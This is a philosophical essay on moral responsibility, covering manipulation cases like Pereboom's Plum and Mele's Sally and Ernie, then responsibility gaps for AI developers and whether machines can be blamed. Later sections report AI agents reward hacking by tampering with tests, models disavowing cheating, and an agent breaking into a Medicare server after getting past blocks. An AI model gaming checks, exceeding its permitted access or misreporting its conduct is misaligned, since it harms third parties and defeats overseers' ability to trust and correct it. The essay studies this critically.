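In all four cases, Plum meets the conditions that leading compatibilists had proposed. No irresistible desire drives him, and he approves of the desires he acts on. He responds sanely to reasons, and he is generally able to control his behaviour in the light of moral ones. The argument then runs:

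1. The radio-controlled Plum isn't responsible for killing Ms White.
2. There is no relevant difference between him and the programmed Plum, or between the programmed Plum and the trained one, or between the trained Plum and the ordinary one.
3. So the ordinary Plum isn't responsible either.
4. So if determinism is true, nobody is responsible for anything.

Pereboom means blame that people deserve just because of what they did, not because blaming them does any good. If he is right and determinism is true, the tenants are wrong to think that their landlord deserves blame, whether or not anyone hypnotised him.

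But these victims may seem innocent for reasons other than determinism. Mele gives another example, of a woman who is manipulated as Sally was but lives in a world where earlier causes leave her choice open. She might kill either of her twin neighbours or faint, and she kills one of them. If she also seems innocent, then manipulation is a problem for some philosophers who think that responsibility requires an open future, as well as for compatibilists.

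### Blaming Plum anyway

A compatibilist can answer Pereboom by insisting that the manipulated Plum is responsible, which philosophers call a hard-line reply. Frankfurt's view leads to this reply in nearly all the usual cases. McKenna defends a more cautious hard-line reply, which takes Pereboom's cases in reverse order.

McKenna asks us to start with the ordinary Plum and imagine him in detail. He had a normal childhood, resents people who wrong him, and can feel remorse or pride about the murder. Someone who hasn't made up her mind about determinism shouldn't assume that this man isn't responsible, since that is what the argument is supposed to prove. Pereboom says there is no relevant difference between one case and the next, so she should be just as undecided about the trained Plum, then the programmed one, and finally the radio-controlled one.

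This shows that we can reason through the cases in either direction, so a lot depends on whether we feel surer about the ordinary Plum or the radio-controlled one. It doesn't show that the radio-controlled Plum is responsible, and McKenna doesn't say it does. Pereboom seems to have the advantage here, because someone who is undecided about the ordinary Plum may be quite sure that a man whose thoughts arrive by radio isn't to blame, and it is usually reasonable to let a confident judgement settle an open question. McKenna could reply that our confidence isn't very reliable in a case so unlike anything we have met. He compares manipulated people with new parents and religious converts, whom we still hold responsible even though their values can change radically without their having foreseen or controlled it.

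D. Moore objects that McKenna and Sofia Jeppsson, another defender of the hard line, put too much weight on how things look from the agent's own point of view. This seems a fair worry, because the radio-controlled Plum would feel as free as anybody else, whether or not he was.

Some hard-line replies are milder. McKenna has suggested that someone like Sally is as responsible for the killing she commits as Chuck is for his, but is responsible for less overall, because Chuck can also be held responsible for having become a killer. Cyr thinks compatibilists should say that some manipulated people are responsible to a lesser degree. This fits how many of us would feel about the hypnotised landlord, whom we might still blame, but less.

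### What might excuse Sally

Compatibilists can instead give what philosophers call a soft-line reply: they can agree that the manipulated person isn't responsible and say that he differs from the rest of us in some way that matters. Pereboom points out in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that anyone who gives this reply needs a plausible condition on responsibility that people in some of the cases fail to meet.

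One possible reply to the case of the radio-controlled Plum is that he isn't really acting. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff 2025) gives a reply of this kind. Pereboom had already changed the case to avoid this problem. In a later version, the neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason, which makes his reasoning more selfish than it would have been. Hearing that our team has lost can also put us in a worse frame of mind, and nobody thinks that takes away our agency. So the new Plum clearly acts, but he also seems more like a man in a bad mood, so it is less obvious that he is blameless.

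Two more general explanations have attracted most of the attention. The first is that Sally isn't responsible because the psychologists wanted the killing and used her to bring it about. The second is that she isn't responsible because her new values bypassed her ability to control her own mental life. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* mentions the capacities to assess, endorse and sustain one's values. Sally had no chance to use these capacities on Chuck's values before they became hers.

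To decide between the explanations, philosophers consider cases without a manipulator. In one, Natalie is as sweet as Sally was until a freak electromagnetic storm over her house changes her in the same way, and she kills her neighbour. If Natalie seems as innocent as Sally, the psychologists can't be what excuses Sally, because nobody is using Natalie. The bypassing view explains both cases. Xiaofei Liu nevertheless argues that such cases favour the view that the manipulator is what matters. De Marco, in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, argues that they give supporters of the bypassing view no reason to abandon it.

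Another of Mele's characters, Ernie, is a problem for the bypassing view. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of her deterministic universe, so she can work out which fertilised egg would grow into a man who brings it about. She creates that egg in a woman called Mary. It grows into Ernie, who thirty years later does what Diana planned.

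Many people feel that Ernie isn't responsible. But Diana can't have bypassed his capacities, because he had none when she acted. Once he had them, he used them as other people do, and formed his values while growing up. So on the bypassing view, nothing distinguishes Ernie from any other person in a deterministic world. Someone who holds that view must say that Ernie is as responsible as the rest of us, or find another excuse for him. On the view that the manipulator matters, Ernie can be excused because Diana planned his act, but Natalie can't be excused.

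McKenna expects this to happen to soft-line replies in general. Whatever condition a compatibilist proposes, Pereboom can describe a manipulator who makes sure the victim meets it. McKenna therefore advises compatibilists to take the hard line early.

It may be better to combine the replies. We could excuse Sally because the psychologists destroyed the values that would have stopped her, and hold Ernie responsible because nobody took anything from him. De Marco and Cyr note that people who give a soft-line reply to some cases often take the hard line on others. Ernie seems much less clearly innocent than Sally. Diana knew what he would do, but he had an ordinary life, and if he had been conceived by chance with the same genes in the same place, he would have done the same thing.

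### Does it matter where ill will comes from?

Talbert, who thinks a psychopath's contempt is enough to justify blaming him, applies the same idea to people whose values somebody else implanted. In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (2009), he accepts that some manipulated people are blameless, such as the soldiers in the film *The Manchurian Candidate*, whom scientists brainwash to speak and move on command. The soldiers' own desires and values play no part, so we can't infer their attitude to anyone from what they do.

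He says something similar about a single overwhelming desire that makes no sense to the person who has it. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being disposed to turn on every radio he saw, though he had no interest in music or news and didn't mind silence. Someone who hurt you because of an irresistible urge like that wouldn't be showing contempt for you. But she would be equally blameless if the urge had arisen by itself, so manipulation isn't what excuses her.

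Talbert's main example is Beth, whom Mele invented before Sally. Beth is a philosopher who doesn't publish enough. Her dean wants her to be more like Ann, a colleague who lives for her work, and secretly has Beth brainwashed until she shares Ann's values. Mele thinks Beth now only appears to govern herself. In Talbert's version, Beth's new ambition leads her to injure Ann to set back Ann's research. He thinks Ann can reasonably resent this. If we told her not to, we would be asking her to treat the injury as if a wild animal had mauled her, when a cool and thoughtful colleague did it on purpose.

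A critic might reply that the contempt isn't really Beth's. Talbert answers that if these values guide her decisions as values normally do, they must be hers in the sense that matters for blame. Someone may doubt that Beth is the same person as before, but Ann only wants to know whether she can blame the woman who injured her.

Mele has suggested that Beth might be an unsuitable target of blame only "for a time". Talbert asks what could change. It is hard to believe that ten years could pass without her doing anything that deserved praise or blame. If she reflected on her values during that time and approved of them, she would be judging them by standards that came from the brainwashing. This is a strong objection to the idea that an implanted value becomes someone's own once she has had time to reflect on it.

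Talbert also turns to Chuck. Mele thinks that Chuck is responsible partly because he made himself what he is. But only someone who already found the life of a killer attractive would choose it, and Chuck didn't choose to find it attractive. If we must be responsible for our values before we can be responsible for acting on them, we have to keep going back until we reach something that nobody chose. (Watson said much the same about Robert Harris, whose childhood made him seem a victim as well as a murderer.)

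Cyr reaches a similar conclusion using a science-fiction story by Greg Egan. Its narrator, Mark, receives an artificial network in his brain, built from the records of four thousand dead men, and uses it to decide what he will enjoy and whom he will love. He worries that his choices aren't his own, but then reflects that everybody inherits tastes from parents and from millions of years of ancestors. Cyr agrees. We all started out with a character we had no control over, so if we ever act freely, it must be possible to act freely from such a character.

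These arguments work well against the demand that people must have *made* their own values, but less well against the more modest demand that nobody should have wiped out the values they already had. Chuck meets the modest demand because nobody tampered with him, and we don't have to trace his character back any further. Sally, Beth and the hypnotised landlord don't meet it. Talbert could still ask why the loss of Sally's old values should matter to George's family, since she showed George as much contempt as Chuck showed Don. The best answer may be that we blame people partly for not resisting their worst desires, and the psychologists took away everything Sally would have used to resist hers. If Talbert is right that blame responds only to ill will, this is a reason to pity her as well, but not to blame her less.

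### What people say when asked

Psychologists have tested whether the manipulator's intentions affect how much people blame the person manipulated. Phillips and Shaw (2015), in *Manipulating morality*, asked 78 American adults to read about a government that destroyed farm machinery and set fire to food stores. Hungry workers then raided a village, stole food and killed people. In one version, the government wanted the raid because it was plotting a war. In the other, it destroyed the machinery and the food by accident. Participants agreed less strongly that the workers should be blamed in the version with the plot (4.35 on average, against 5.32 in the accident version), even though the workers didn't know about it.

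A second study, with 334 participants, tested whether it mattered that the government wanted that specific raid. In both versions, the government wanted the workers to attack a particular village, which its news channel said had plenty of food. The workers attacked that village in one version and a village on the opposite side of the country in the other. Participants blamed the workers slightly less when they attacked the village the government had planned for them to attack (3.89, against 4.27). They blamed the government about equally in both versions.

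Phillips and Shaw conclude that a manipulator's intentions reduce the manipulated person's blame only if they precisely match the act. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The difference in blame is small, and it might have another explanation. Hungry people who attack a village where they have heard there is food are easier to understand than people who hear the same news and attack a different village.

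Their other results are more convincing. In further studies, which used four different stories, people blamed the manipulated person less when they thought the manipulator had *made* him do it. How badly they thought the manipulator had behaved didn't explain the effect, so they weren't simply moving blame from one party to the other. In the last study, with 300 people, participants thought the situation itself, such as the hunger, did as much to cause the act when the situation was an accident as when somebody had planned it. So imagining a worse famine doesn't seem to be why they blamed the workers less.

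But the workers, unlike Sally, were ordinary people under pressure whose values nobody had changed. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, came closer to her case in seven experiments, each with 480 people and the same six basic stories. In one story, Cedric is having breakfast outside a Manhattan bistro when a tourist who wants him dead drops a pill from a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, and he jumps up and knocks the table over, which sends Cedric backwards onto his head. For comparison, other participants read that a pigeon dropped a nut into the coffee, and that the businessman killed Cedric because he preferred that to being scalded.

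Participants rated the second person in each story, such as the businessman, on a scale from 1 to 7 for moral responsibility, free will, blame and causing the death. The average of these ratings was 3.52 if somebody had manipulated him in this way and 5.74 if an animal or object had set things off. The other experiments took the tourist's part in the story to pieces:

| What the first person in the story adds | Average rating of the second person |
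|---|---|
| Is a human being, acts on purpose, or foresees the second person's reaction (three experiments) | No significant change |
| Intends the second person's act, but not the death | Falls from 4.93 to 4.53 |
| Also intends the death | Falls from 5.44 to 4.87, but only if the second person intends it too |
| Uses a drug or similar means instead of changing the surroundings | Falls from 5.42 to 3.63 if the second person intends the death |

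So the ratings fell only when the first person intended the second person's act. But that intention made only a small difference by itself, and bypassing the second person's reasoning made a much larger one. Even the small difference may have little to do with control, because the businessman's murderous intentions also lowered ratings of the tourist, whom he couldn't have influenced. Perhaps people hold each person a little less responsible when someone else wanted the same thing.

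Murray and Lombrozo think their results damage Pereboom's kind of argument. On average, people judged a manipulated killer not responsible only if the manipulator had bypassed his reasoning. But determinism doesn't bypass anybody's reasoning, since people in a deterministic world still act on what they think and want. So if the argument begins with a victim who seems clearly innocent, he differs from the rest of us in a relevant way. This is a good point about Sally and the radio-controlled Plum. It doesn't deal with Ernie, whose reasoning nobody bypassed, though the results suggest that people might hold him more responsible than Mele's readers often do.

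They also report a study by Feltz in which people gave significantly different answers for each of Pereboom's four cases. Pereboom can say that these people overlooked the similarities between the cases, but not that the similarities are obvious to everyone. Feltz also found that a brain tumour reduced responsibility significantly less than an intentional manipulator did. If so, ordinary people care about the manipulator as well as about bypassing, and they wouldn't treat Natalie quite like Sally. Philosophers still have to decide whether a tumour ought to excuse someone less than manipulation by a team of psychologists does, since these studies show only what people think.

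### Missing reasons and borrowed values

A person may lack moral concern without anybody having interfered with him, and somebody may interfere with a person who still has some moral concern. The two problems about blame can therefore arise separately or together:

| | Nobody else set the person's aims | Somebody else set them |
|---|---|---|
| Has some moral concern | A man who steals from a friend and hates himself for it: neither problem | The programmed Plum, who is often but not always selfish: only the origin of his values is a problem |
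| Lacks moral concern | Chuck, and the landlord as first described: they may have had no reason to act better | Sally after the operation, and the hypnotised landlord: both problems |

Subjectivists about reasons can't distinguish Chuck from Sally. On their view, a person's reasons depend on what she would care about if she were fully informed, and after the operation Sally values what Chuck values. So if their circumstances are otherwise alike, she has as much reason to spare George as Chuck has to spare Don, which may be none. Learning about the operation might give her more reason to spare George if it horrified her, but someone with Chuck's values would more likely be pleased to have lost her scruples.

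A subjectivist who thinks that blame requires a strong reason to act better must therefore excuse both of them for the killings. If she wants to blame Chuck and not Sally, she must find a difference in their histories. Chuck's guilt as a boy shows that he had some concern for the animals, and so some reason to stop. Perhaps we can blame him for deliberately getting rid of that concern, which Sally did not do. But a little squeamishness may not amount to a strong reason. Even if it did, Chuck would be blameworthy for something he did when he was young, and Don's family want to blame him for killing Don.

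If she thinks instead that ill will is enough for blame, she can blame both killers, as Talbert does, or she can also require that nobody erased the wrongdoer's earlier values. Her theory of reasons is compatible with either choice. An expressivist can also go either way, because she thinks whether implanted values excuse people is a moral question that she has to answer by moral argument.

However we judge the hypnotised landlord, his partner is to blame for hypnotising him and for what he did to the tenants through him. Blaming the landlord doesn't reduce the blame the partner deserves. But if the landlord now cheats the partner as well, the partner, unlike the tenants, seems badly placed to complain.

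Patrick Todd used a similar thought to attack compatibilism. He imagined a God who designs a deterministic world, knowing that Ernie will commit a murder in it, and then blames Ernie. Todd thinks that God has no right to do this, and that the best explanation is that Ernie isn't blameworthy. As De Marco and Cyr report, Matt King replied that if Ernie weren't blameworthy, it would be wrong for anybody to blame him, so Todd's explanation doesn't show why it seems especially wrong for God. Similarly, the partner can't decently reproach the landlord for being ruthless, because the partner made him ruthless, but it doesn't follow that the tenants can't.

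## 2004 to today: the makers of machines that learn

Companies that train AI systems set out to give something its aims, as the landlord's partner did. The partner wanted a ruthless manager and got one, but the companies often end up with behaviour they didn't want. When such a system does harm, its makers can say they neither intended nor foresaw it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this can leave a "responsibility gap", a harm that seems to call for blame although nobody is a fitting target.

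### How companies set a system's objectives

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts as a program with billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the developer adjusts these numbers until the model is good at predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. The model picks up facts and ways of arguing from this text, along with a good deal about how people lie and cut corners, but it doesn't yet reliably do what anyone asks.

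Next, in reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts the numbers so that behaviour with a high score, or reward, becomes more likely. Companies also write down how they want a model to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, and can train the model to follow these principles. Finally, users give the model instructions, while the developer's instructions run in the background, as Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. An AI agent, which carries out tasks such as booking a ticket, therefore works under instructions from both.

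The result can differ from what the developer wanted because the developer can reward only what the score measures. Suppose a company asks a model to repair a faulty program and gives it points if the program passes automatic tests. The model can get the points by repairing the program or by tampering with the tests. If tampering works, training makes the model more likely to do it again. NIST, the American standards agency, describes such "reward hacking" as a problem that developers have begun to encounter as they rely more on reinforcement learning. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), agents sometimes cheat after people have told them not to, even while mentioning the instruction in their reasoning.

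In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published figures on how often AI agents cheat, based on 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a rate of 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Presumably none of these companies wanted to sell a model that cheats. Gray Swan attributes the cheating to training, in which a model can learn to pass a check without doing the task.

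Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models and found that their rates of cheating varied sharply with how developers had trained them after pretraining. The rates ran from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Differences this large suggest that developers can do something about cheating, which makes it harder for them to call it an unavoidable by-product of their methods. The figures don't show what the companies with lower rates did, however.

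So developers are somewhere between the psychologists who gave Sally a killer's values and the freak storm that did the same to Natalie. They change a system's behaviour on purpose, as the psychologists did, but nobody planned the cheating, just as nobody planned what the storm did.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for a harm only if he had some control over it and knew, or should have known, that it might happen. If a lift falls because an engineer miscalculated the strength of the cable, the engineer had control and should have known the cable might break. Engineers at an AI company design a model's training, but they don't write code to make it cheat. If the model cheats, its behavior results from billions of numbers that nobody chose one by one.

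Matthias thought machines that learn undermine the usual case for blaming manufacturers. As Krook summarises his argument, manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but a machine that learns may act in ways that its manufacturer can't foresee. The manufacturer then lacks the control that responsibility requires. Society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

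Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft under the control of an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked whom we could hold responsible for this war crime:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. The more the aircraft decides for itself, the less they control what it does.
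- The commanding officer sent the aircraft into battle, but he didn't choose this target and couldn't have predicted that the aircraft would.
- The aircraft did choose the target, but it is hard to see how anyone could punish it. (Whether a machine can share the blame is a separate question.)

Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because people can fight a war justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

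He compared blaming the programmers with blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The comparison seems too generous to today's developers, who can choose a system's rewards, train it repeatedly to see how it turns out, and delay its release until the results improve. Parents can't do any of this with a child. Developers are closer to Diana, the goddess who designed Ernie, but they have only some of her power and can't predict, as she could, exactly what their creation will do thirty years later. Their limited foresight makes it harder to blame them for a particular act, but it also raises the question of why anyone would release something so unpredictable.

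### Is there really a gap?

Peter Königs doubts that responsibility gaps are much of a problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that people who worry about them need to say more clearly when they occur and why they matter. A state can regulate companies and make them pay for damage without establishing that anyone is blameworthy, which addresses the worry that companies might become careless if nobody could blame them. Königs also tries to answer Sparrow's thought about just wars, which is another reason to worry about the gaps.

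Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp go further in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023) and deny that there are any responsibility gaps. On their view, either nobody is to blame for the harm, so no blame is missing, or some people are indirectly to blame, such as the designers, the manufacturer or the regulators. They think the real problem is a gap in control, because some machines don't govern their own behaviour well enough to keep the risk to other people morally acceptable.

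Suppose one company tests its system for a year and fixes every fault it finds, while another doesn't test at all. Each system then empties a customer's bank account. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp can say that people at the careless company are to blame and that the careful company may have been unlucky. The careful company's customer has lost just as much money and may want someone to blame, but his wanting this isn't evidence that anyone is to blame. Their reply is persuasive as long as we can tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, which is difficult with a new technology whose dangers nobody has measured for long.

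Other philosophers accept that there can be a gap and ask people to fill it. Trystan Goetze argues in *Mind the Gap* (2022) that computing professionals ought to take responsibility for the systems they design, even when they aren't blameworthy for the harm those systems cause. He thinks they are morally entangled with what their systems do. Williams's blameless lorry driver is in a similar position.

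In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener suggests that someone can take responsibility for a harm after the event simply by saying so, much as people give permission by consenting. The person then has a duty to answer for the harm, which could include explaining it and apologising. Kiener rejects an earlier proposal that a military commander should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does.

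He seems right to reject it. A man who confesses to his brother's burglary may go to prison for it, but he doesn't become a fitting target of the victim's resentment, because volunteering to answer for something can't make it true that one showed ill will. Kiener's proposal is also limited in dealing with an indifferent company, which may decline to volunteer. Goetze can say that its engineers are still required to come forward. A subjectivist about reasons will then ask, as Foot did about morality in general, what reason this requirement gives an engineer who doesn't care.

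### The harm and the reckless release

Suppose a man lets an untrained dog run loose in a playground. The parents can resent this even if the dog bites nobody, because it shows how little he cares whether their children get hurt. If the dog does bite a child, they may also blame him for the bite. Blaming him for the bite is harder to defend in detail, since he didn't want it and couldn't have said which child was in danger, but neither fact affects the judgement that he was reckless.

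People can blame a developer for a reckless release without deciding whether the developer is also to blame for everything the system later does. A developer needs to know much less to be reckless than to foresee a particular harm. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, described models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code. The models weren't confused about what users wanted, and they disavowed cheating when METR asked them about it. After that, any large developer had grounds to expect that a capable agent might break rules to get a better score, even if nobody could say which ones.

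Makers meet the control and knowledge conditions for blame for releasing a system, even if they seem not to meet them for the harm it causes. They decide whether to release it, and they can find out a lot about the risks. Anyone who thinks ill will is enough for blame can therefore blame people who release a dangerous system without caring who gets hurt.

If a subjectivist thinks that blame requires the wrongdoer to have had a strong reason to act better, managers who care about nobody's safety present the same problem as the landlord. But perhaps few managers are so indifferent, and most want the respect of people who would be appalled by such indifference. The more common difficulty may be what Krook calls the problem of many hands, where a company does something bad but no one person clearly did it. One employee notices a fault but assumes that a colleague is handling it, and another sets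 the release date without asking about faults. Each may have shown only slight disregard, even though the victim may want to blame someone severely.

### Whom people blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with participants from Britain and the United States. They read about an AI system that hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, and rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses and how much it was to blame.

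In the first experiment, with 50 people, a user called Henry Brown asks the system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides by itself to hack the bank. The participants blamed the system much more than Brown (78.4 against 45 on average) and thought it did more to cause the losses (80.4 against 42.2).

The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the system decided for itself. The third, with 160 people, reversed the roles, so that the system gave the instruction and a human being did the hacking:

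| Who decided what | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to hack the bank | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user asks for money, and the AI decides to hack the bank | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |
| The AI tells a human to hack the bank | 86.5 | 57.2 |
| The AI asks a human for money, and the human decides to hack the bank | 93.8 | 25.3 |

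Ratings of causation followed the same pattern. When one party asked only for money, participants put most of the blame on the party that chose the crime, whether human or machine. When one party ordered the crime and the other carried it out, participants put most of the blame on the human, whether the human gave the order or followed it. They also blamed a human who decided to hack the bank more than a machine that made the same decision.

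The fourth experiment, with 160 participants, added the developer. In one version, Brown orders the hacking, and the developer has released the system to get ahead of competitors despite tests showing that it could attack banks. In the other, Brown only asks for money and leaves the system unsupervised, and the developer has never run the tests. When Brown ordered the hacking, participants blamed him more than the developer but thought the developer was better able to foresee it. When he only asked for money, they thought the developer and the system had contributed about equally to the losses. They judged the developer much the same whether it had ignored the tests or skipped them.

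Mentioning the developer lowered Brown's ratings but hardly changed the system's. Something similar happened in the fifth experiment, again with 160 people, which described the system as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the version where Brown only asks for money, his blame rating fell to 28.2, from 49.7 in the second experiment, although he did the same thing in both. People seem to blame a person less when there are more candidates for blame in a story, so we should be cautious about reading much into any single rating.

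Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the responsibility gap, since participants still held humans responsible even when the system chose the crime. But the developer in their stories was always careless, and Matthias was worried about makers who could not have foreseen the harm. Even if participants had also blamed a developer who tested the system properly and found no problem, this would have shown only that people blame developers in such cases, and they may be wrong to do so.

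### The Medicare breach

A real case arose in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a medical statistics website of Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent was an experimental model for internal use and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had given it research questions as part of its training and evaluation, including one about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. It was supposed to answer them from published statistics.

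The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its commands without a password. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had found a way around blocks that told it "no". OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient's records, and ministers called the impact relatively minor.

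Documents that a minister later gave to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes, make it possible to follow who knew what:

- 19 June, Australian time: the agent breaks in. Nobody at the agency notices.
- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after agents attacked the platform Hugging Face in July and the company began reviewing its earlier tests.
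- 10 September: OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff see the message the next afternoon.
- 15 September: the agency confirms that the weakness is real. The prime minister's office hears of the incident nine days after the email.
- 24 September: the government tells the public.
- 28 September: OpenAI apologises in a post, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

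According to the email, OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords and keys. The later statement, as IT-Online reproduces it, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved, so the government's initial information seems to have been incomplete.

Matthias's argument has some force in the case of the break-in. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the model to hack anything or expected it to attack this site. But people there did decide to give a model without the usual safeguards access to the internet. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during training, and that an alarm goes off if they misuse the internet. This allowed OpenAI to report another hack to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian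 government hacks ‘not good enough’*. If OpenAI could add such an alarm within a few months, it could probably have had one in June.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp could call this a gap in control and look for indirect blame among the people who designed or approved the tests. Someone who follows Königs might say it matters little whether anyone was to blame for the break-in, provided OpenAI prevents the next one. That is easy to accept about skin-cream statistics, but would be harder to accept if the agent had copied patients' records. Goetze would expect the engineers to take responsibility even if they had been careful. Kwon at least tried to do what Kiener describes when he appeared before the committee, apologised and answered questions about something he hadn't personally done.

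We can judge the delay without any of these theories. For about four weeks, people at OpenAI knew about the breach and didn't tell Australia. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon said that they had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and admitted that the response "was not good enough". The people at OpenAI had control and knew what had happened. It is less clear whether the delay showed indifference to Australians or only poor judgement in an unfamiliar situation. In the company's favour, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

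Even a subjectivist can blame those responsible for the delay if they cared about keeping Australia's trust, because that gave them a reason to speak up sooner. Kwon talked as if they did care, whereas the landlord would have seen no reason to write to anyone.

### Paying without being at fault

Australian police did not open a criminal investigation into the breach, but it exposed a gap in the reporting rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to report such incidents, according to Jose's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November the government promised to make reporting compulsory. It also accepted a review that suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent", which Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes. A company would commit the offence if a model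 it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The offence therefore comes close to punishing a reckless release, though only when harm follows.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants in civil lawsuits who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This blocks the simplest legal use of Matthias's argument. But defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it, and anyone who sues for negligence still has to prove it.

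The European Union went further with its Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused him damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes, whereas Matthias had thought that such unpredictability takes responsibility away from the manufacturer.

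The directive gives member states until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and covers products that reach the market after that date. But a manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so part of Matthias's excuse still applies. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. A similar law in Australia would therefore not have helped Services Australia, a government agency. Nor would the directive have covered OpenAI's model, which the company had never put on the market. Krook wants developers to be strictly liable, that is, liable without fault, for harm to the public and for risks to society as a whole.

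Under liability without fault, a court can hold an indifferent company answerable without making any claim about its reasons. The court doesn't have to decide whether the managers cared about the victim, or whether sound deliberation would have led them to care. Even an error theorist can support such a law because she wants victims to be compensated and companies to take precautions. A subjectivist can add that the law gives the managers a reason to be careful, since they presumably want to keep the company's money.

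But having to pay doesn't make a company blameworthy, since a careful manufacturer may have to pay too. If precautions cost more than compensation, an indifferent company may keep paying and change nothing. People who resent the company for this want more than compensation, because they object to its managers' contempt for them. The law doesn't settle whether Ng or Darwall is right about what such blame implies.

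## 2016 to today: whether the machine itself can be blamed

Sparrow didn't think anyone could hold his imaginary aircraft responsible, because nobody can punish a machine that can't suffer. Other philosophers have denied that machines can be responsible because they lack feelings, understanding, or the ability to reflect on their own desires. Hakli and Mäkelä point out in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016) that engineers can reply to all of these arguments by promising to build the missing capacity into the next model.

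Hakli and Mäkelä, two philosophers in Helsinki, therefore assume for the sake of argument that engineers could build a robot that is conscious, has emotions, foresees the consequences of its actions, and reflects on its values, keeping those it thinks the best reasons support. They argue that the robot still wouldn't be responsible, because of how it acquired its capacities and values.

### Values that a robot can't give up

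The argument relies on Mele's view that responsibility depends partly on a person's history. It runs roughly like this:

1. An agent is morally responsible only if it governs itself, and it governs itself only if its values are authentically its own.
2. A value isn't authentically an agent's own if the agent is psychologically unable to get rid of it and didn't arrange to be in that position.
3. A robot does nothing, and doesn't even learn, unless somebody builds in an objective, such as a reward to maximise.
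4. The robot can't get rid of this objective, and it didn't arrange that.
5. So the robot isn't responsible for actions that stem from the objective.

A robot may learn to behave in ways that surprise its designers, but its built-in objective guides what it learns. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast the robot with a soldier's son who adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he begins to doubt what he is doing, gives up nearly everything he believed in, and becomes a peace activist.

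Critics say that genes and upbringing determine people just as engineers determine robots. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of determination matters. But they also say that the compulsion needn't come from another agent, which makes their answer harder to defend. People didn't arrange to have their aversion to pain, and they can't get rid of it. If such drives don't excuse us, because we can still give up most of our other values, then a robot with an equally general built-in drive might not have an excuse either.

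The third step also fits language models less well than it fits the robots of 2016, because a model doesn't normally receive any reward once people are using it. Any values it has come from its training and may differ from the reward. It probably can't remove these values itself, since it usually can't retrain itself, but that depends on the system and could change.

Some philosophers have suggested that a person and a machine can together form a "hybrid" agent, in which the machine bears part of the responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä reject this in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), arguing that something that can't be a moral agent can't be partly responsible.

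### Ernie or Sally?

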